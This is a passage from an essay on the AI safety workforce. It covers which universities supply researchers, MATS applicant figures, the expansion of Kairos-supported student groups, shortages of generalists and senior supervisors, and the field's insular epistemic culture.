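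Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* includes even a reliable count of the people working full-time in the field in 2026 in its list of desired data. The available evidence is indirect. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* names Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the biggest producers of AI safety articles, and describes them as well known for their strength in AI. Briefly's *Where OpenAI employees went to college* reports a similar pattern at OpenAI, where most jobs are not in safety, with Stanford leading by a wide margin, followed by Berkeley, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. That ranking comes from a social media chart based on online professional profiles, so it is only a rough guide.

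Carnegie Mellon is the most informative university on both lists because it is still a leading producer of AI safety research even though CEA left it out in 2021, after a reader had recommended it for its strength in AI. This suggests that computer science departments account for at least part of the field's concentration. Stanford, Berkeley and MIT can't help separate the effect of strength in AI from the effect of extra support for EA groups, because they had both.

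Oxford, Cambridge and Yale would make a better test because they had well-staffed EA groups in 2021 but are not among the leading universities named in either source. If their graduates were much more common in AI safety than in machine learning generally, strength in computer science could not easily explain the difference. Oxford and Cambridge did well in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, but it covered several fields, so it does not show whether this is true of AI safety.

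Chinese authors account for a smaller share of AI safety research than of AI research overall, although China still ranks second in safety research. These figures count only articles with an English title or abstract. EA groups may have contributed to the gap, since CEA's list included no university in mainland China, but differences in what governments and companies fund could explain it just as well.

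*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field, gives other reasons jobs cluster in a few countries. People working on American policy usually need to live in or near Washington, and some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance. One commenter on the review added that most fellowships and jobs are in the United States, Britain and the European Union, and that the few open to people elsewhere are for technical work.

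### Who applies to MATS

MATS publishes some of the most detailed figures on people trying to enter the field, covering their degrees, gender and race but not their universities. The table's figures come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026), except the share of women among applicants who gave their gender, which is calculated from *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026).

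| Cohort | Completed applications | Bachelor's level | Master's level | Doctoral level | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,184 | 44% | 32% | 20% | Not collected |
| 7 | 878 | 38% | 34% | 24% | 24% |
| 8 | 1,454 | 36% | 33% | 27% | 27% |
| 9 | 1,296 | 35% | 36% | 28% | 29% |
| 10 (summer 2026) | 2,210 | Not comparable | Not comparable | Not comparable | 31% |

Applicants to MATS became more educated between the sixth and ninth cohorts. The program's written summary describes the opposite trend, but it seems to rely on the tenth cohort, whose percentages add up to only 75%. Women made up a growing share of applicants and were about as likely as men to meet the mentors' standard.

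MATS made only about 120 offers to the roughly 2,200 people who applied for summer 2026. Among the MATS alumni who answered the 2024 survey, 40% were at bachelor's level when they took part in the program, 40% at master's level and 20% at doctoral level.

Selection this severe could make the field narrower than its pool of applicants. MATS found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted admission better than any other kind of reference. Such references only modestly predicted mentors' later ratings, and other information in the application explained most of that relationship. Students at Berkeley or Oxford can probably get to know people at these organisations more easily than students in Ohio. MATS's analysis nevertheless recommends pointing out such references to reviewers.

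The admissions process also seems to turn away many people who would have done well. In three cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. A coding test predicted who would be admitted but not how well they would do afterward. Student groups on more campuses would bring in more applicants but would not increase the number admitted.

### AI safety groups at more universities

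Paid organisers are now spread much more widely than in 2021. In November 2021, Oxford and Cambridge had nearly a third of the organiser time at CEA's focus universities. In autumn 2025, Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship for organisers of AI safety groups had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, so most of these universities had only one fellow.

Kairos also runs SPAR, a part-time remote programme that matches aspiring researchers with mentors. Its autumn 2025 round had 309 participants in 55 countries. Kairos (2026) reports 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 people.

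It is harder to tell whether recruiting from more universities has made the workforce less concentrated. Kairos identified about 80 people who took full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after taking part in its programmes, but it did not publish their universities. If most came from Stanford and MIT, the field would be about as concentrated as before, even with groups at many more universities.

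Georgia Tech is the best-documented success outside CEA's lists. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026) report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that the group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles, in what they call an outlier year. The roles include short paid fellowships as well as permanent jobs, so the figure is not directly comparable with CEA's target of eight highly engaged people a year at each pilot university. It still shows that a group at a university CEA passed over can get students into the field in numbers that would be considered good at Harvard.

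The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative accepted 169 people onto its introductory courses that year, by its own approximate figures: 70 undergraduates, 72 graduate students and 27 non-students. One member became an organiser soon after having dinner with another member, completed a fellowship, and is now chief of staff at METR, which tests what AI models can do.

About half of the participants in the group's technical courses dropped out. Of about 40 people who joined a more demanding training programme, only two still work with the group. Khire and colleagues now advise other organisers to concentrate on a few exceptional people. They also noticed that almost everyone who went on to a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in AI safety, had shown an interest early on. The group may therefore have done more to find and help people already inclined to do this work than to persuade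 others to start.

Georgia Tech is one of America's leading engineering universities, so its group's results are weak evidence of what a group could achieve at an ordinary one. They are a good reason to choose universities by their strength in the relevant subject rather than by how many senators and Nobel laureates they have produced.

Only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group, according to a count by the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds. Even among the top 30, about 200,000 students attend a university without one. The initiative's organisers believe many of the universities without a group have students who could run one but have never considered it or don't know that help is available. They plan to look for these students, advise them, and do some of the early organising themselves.

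Their list of 36 priority institutions includes Pennsylvania, one of CEA's ten pilot universities, and Swarthmore, a focus university in 2021. Extra support for effective altruism on a campus evidently did not always lead to an AI safety group. The list also includes Ohio State, which critics of CEA's strategy had cited as an example of a neglected university, and two historically Black institutions, Howard and Spelman.

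This is still a list of selective or well-known institutions, and Kairos speaks of starting groups at "top universities". But it is about twice as long as CEA's 2021 list, and it comes on top of support for existing groups elsewhere. Money is also less of a constraint than it was. Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years, although this also pays for SPAR, workshops and help for new organisations.

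### Too many junior researchers

A field that recruits from hundreds of universities can still attract only one kind of worker. In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, Clay (2025) counted more than 20 full-time fellowships for people entering AI safety but knew of only three for those who did not want to be researchers, each of which accepted at most 2% of applicants. Clay had completed a selective programme for people about to start university, then spent six months applying for fellowships without success.

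Clay argues that the fellowships test people for the wrong job. Someone might be better than 94% of applicants at research and better than 99% at government or advocacy work. A fellowship that takes only the top 5% of researchers will reject this person. Those who get in gain contacts and evidence of their commitment, and some later move into management or policy, where they use their second-best skills.

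Some of Clay's readers disagreed about how much this matters. One, who had done a lot of hiring, would rather train a researcher to manage people than hire a manager with a business degree who could not judge which technical work was important. A former civil servant agreed, and had once taught mathematics to non-technical people at an EA organisation, but they all dropped out. These replies are persuasive about managing a research team, but less so about running a media campaign or an organisation's finances.

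Clay also relied on Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, in which leadership, policy expertise and media skills ranked as the most valuable to recruit for. That survey covered the whole EA movement, but the evidence about AI safety itself has grown since then, and much of it supports Clay. In April 2026 Kairos argued that the field's biggest shortage had shifted from researchers to generalists, people who can run programmes and organisations.

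*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found a similar shortage, though it also counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy work, more than the three Clay counted. The difference is probably because some governance fellowships also train researchers. Its conclusions about policy are less certain than those about other areas, because few policy organisations publish what they need.

The shortage of experienced people may be more serious. The review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number who worked in the whole field a year earlier. Many need supervision, and there are too few senior researchers to provide it. Organisations therefore prefer to hire people who can already work independently. Senior operations staff are also scarce, and only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants.

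CEA's choice of universities did little to cause the shortage of supervisors for junior AI safety researchers. Student groups at any university recruit people at the beginning of their careers, so a new group at Ohio State would add to the supply of junior researchers just as one at Stanford does. CEA's decision in 2020 to concentrate on students instead of mid-career professionals probably mattered more, since some of those professionals could have been supervising these recruits by now.

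Universities may matter more for generalists. The review suggests that people who do not get into a research fellowship have their best chance of a job through personal connections, which are easier to make on a campus with a well-connected group. Training programmes have started to respond. MATS has added a track for founders and people who want to build the field, and Kairos helped launch a residency for generalists and is planning workshops for mid-career professionals.

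Kairos has become more enthusiastic about students. It used to estimate that its most promising participants would need one to three years to start contributing, and now estimates five to nine months. This is its own impression of a small, selected group, but if it is right, recruiting students could be worthwhile even if advanced AI arrives soon. Kairos thinks people are moving faster mainly because they feel more urgency. Some are leaving university before they graduate, so they could miss out on the degree and connections that made students at elite universities attractive recruits.

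### How the field's ideas spread

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies how people in the field come to share ideas about what to believe and how to find things out. It traces how effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety brought several communities together. It then examines four ways these ideas spread: online career advice and forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

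A student in Hanoi can read the same forum and enter the same competition as a student at Stanford, and groups in both places may teach the same introductory course. Recruiting at more universities could therefore bring in people from more varied backgrounds without making their ideas about AI much more varied. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe the AI safety community in depth, not to compare it with others, so their study can't show whether it is more uniform than, say, climate science.

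Shazeda Ahmed, the study's lead author, has been more critical in interviews. According to the notes to Computer Says Maybe's *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, the community keeps itself going by reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American hostility towards China. Kairos explains the recent rush of applicants differently, noting that many of them mention actual events, such as the arrival of Claude Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic. The accounts are compatible, since a community that expects danger will notice such events sooner and may read more into them.

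Edwards, the Stanford professor, worried about the field's distance from universities. He found its online writing very readable and saw that writers revised their posts in response to comments, but he thought this process lacked the precision of expert review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths. Mukobi originally planned for Stanford's group to avoid approaching AI professors who did not share its concerns.

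Published research looks less isolated. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of co-authorship on 200 AI safety papers from between 2015 and 2025, found universities at the centre of the network and the leading AI companies surprisingly insular. A small group of researchers with several affiliations connected the two. Its authors were still asking readers to check the data, and the analysis doesn't cover the forum posts that Edwards had in mind.

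Academic review also has limits. The editors of the journal issue that published Ahmed's study argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists restrict what mainstream computer science journals can publish (quoted in Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*).

Some student groups have moved closer to their universities since 2023. In 2023, Stanford was about to offer an alignment class taught by a postdoctoral fellow, which Edwards welcomed as "a regular Stanford class". At Georgia Tech, organisers met roughly eight new professors in 2025–26, and at least six faculty members have promised to contribute to a proposed AI safety research centre.
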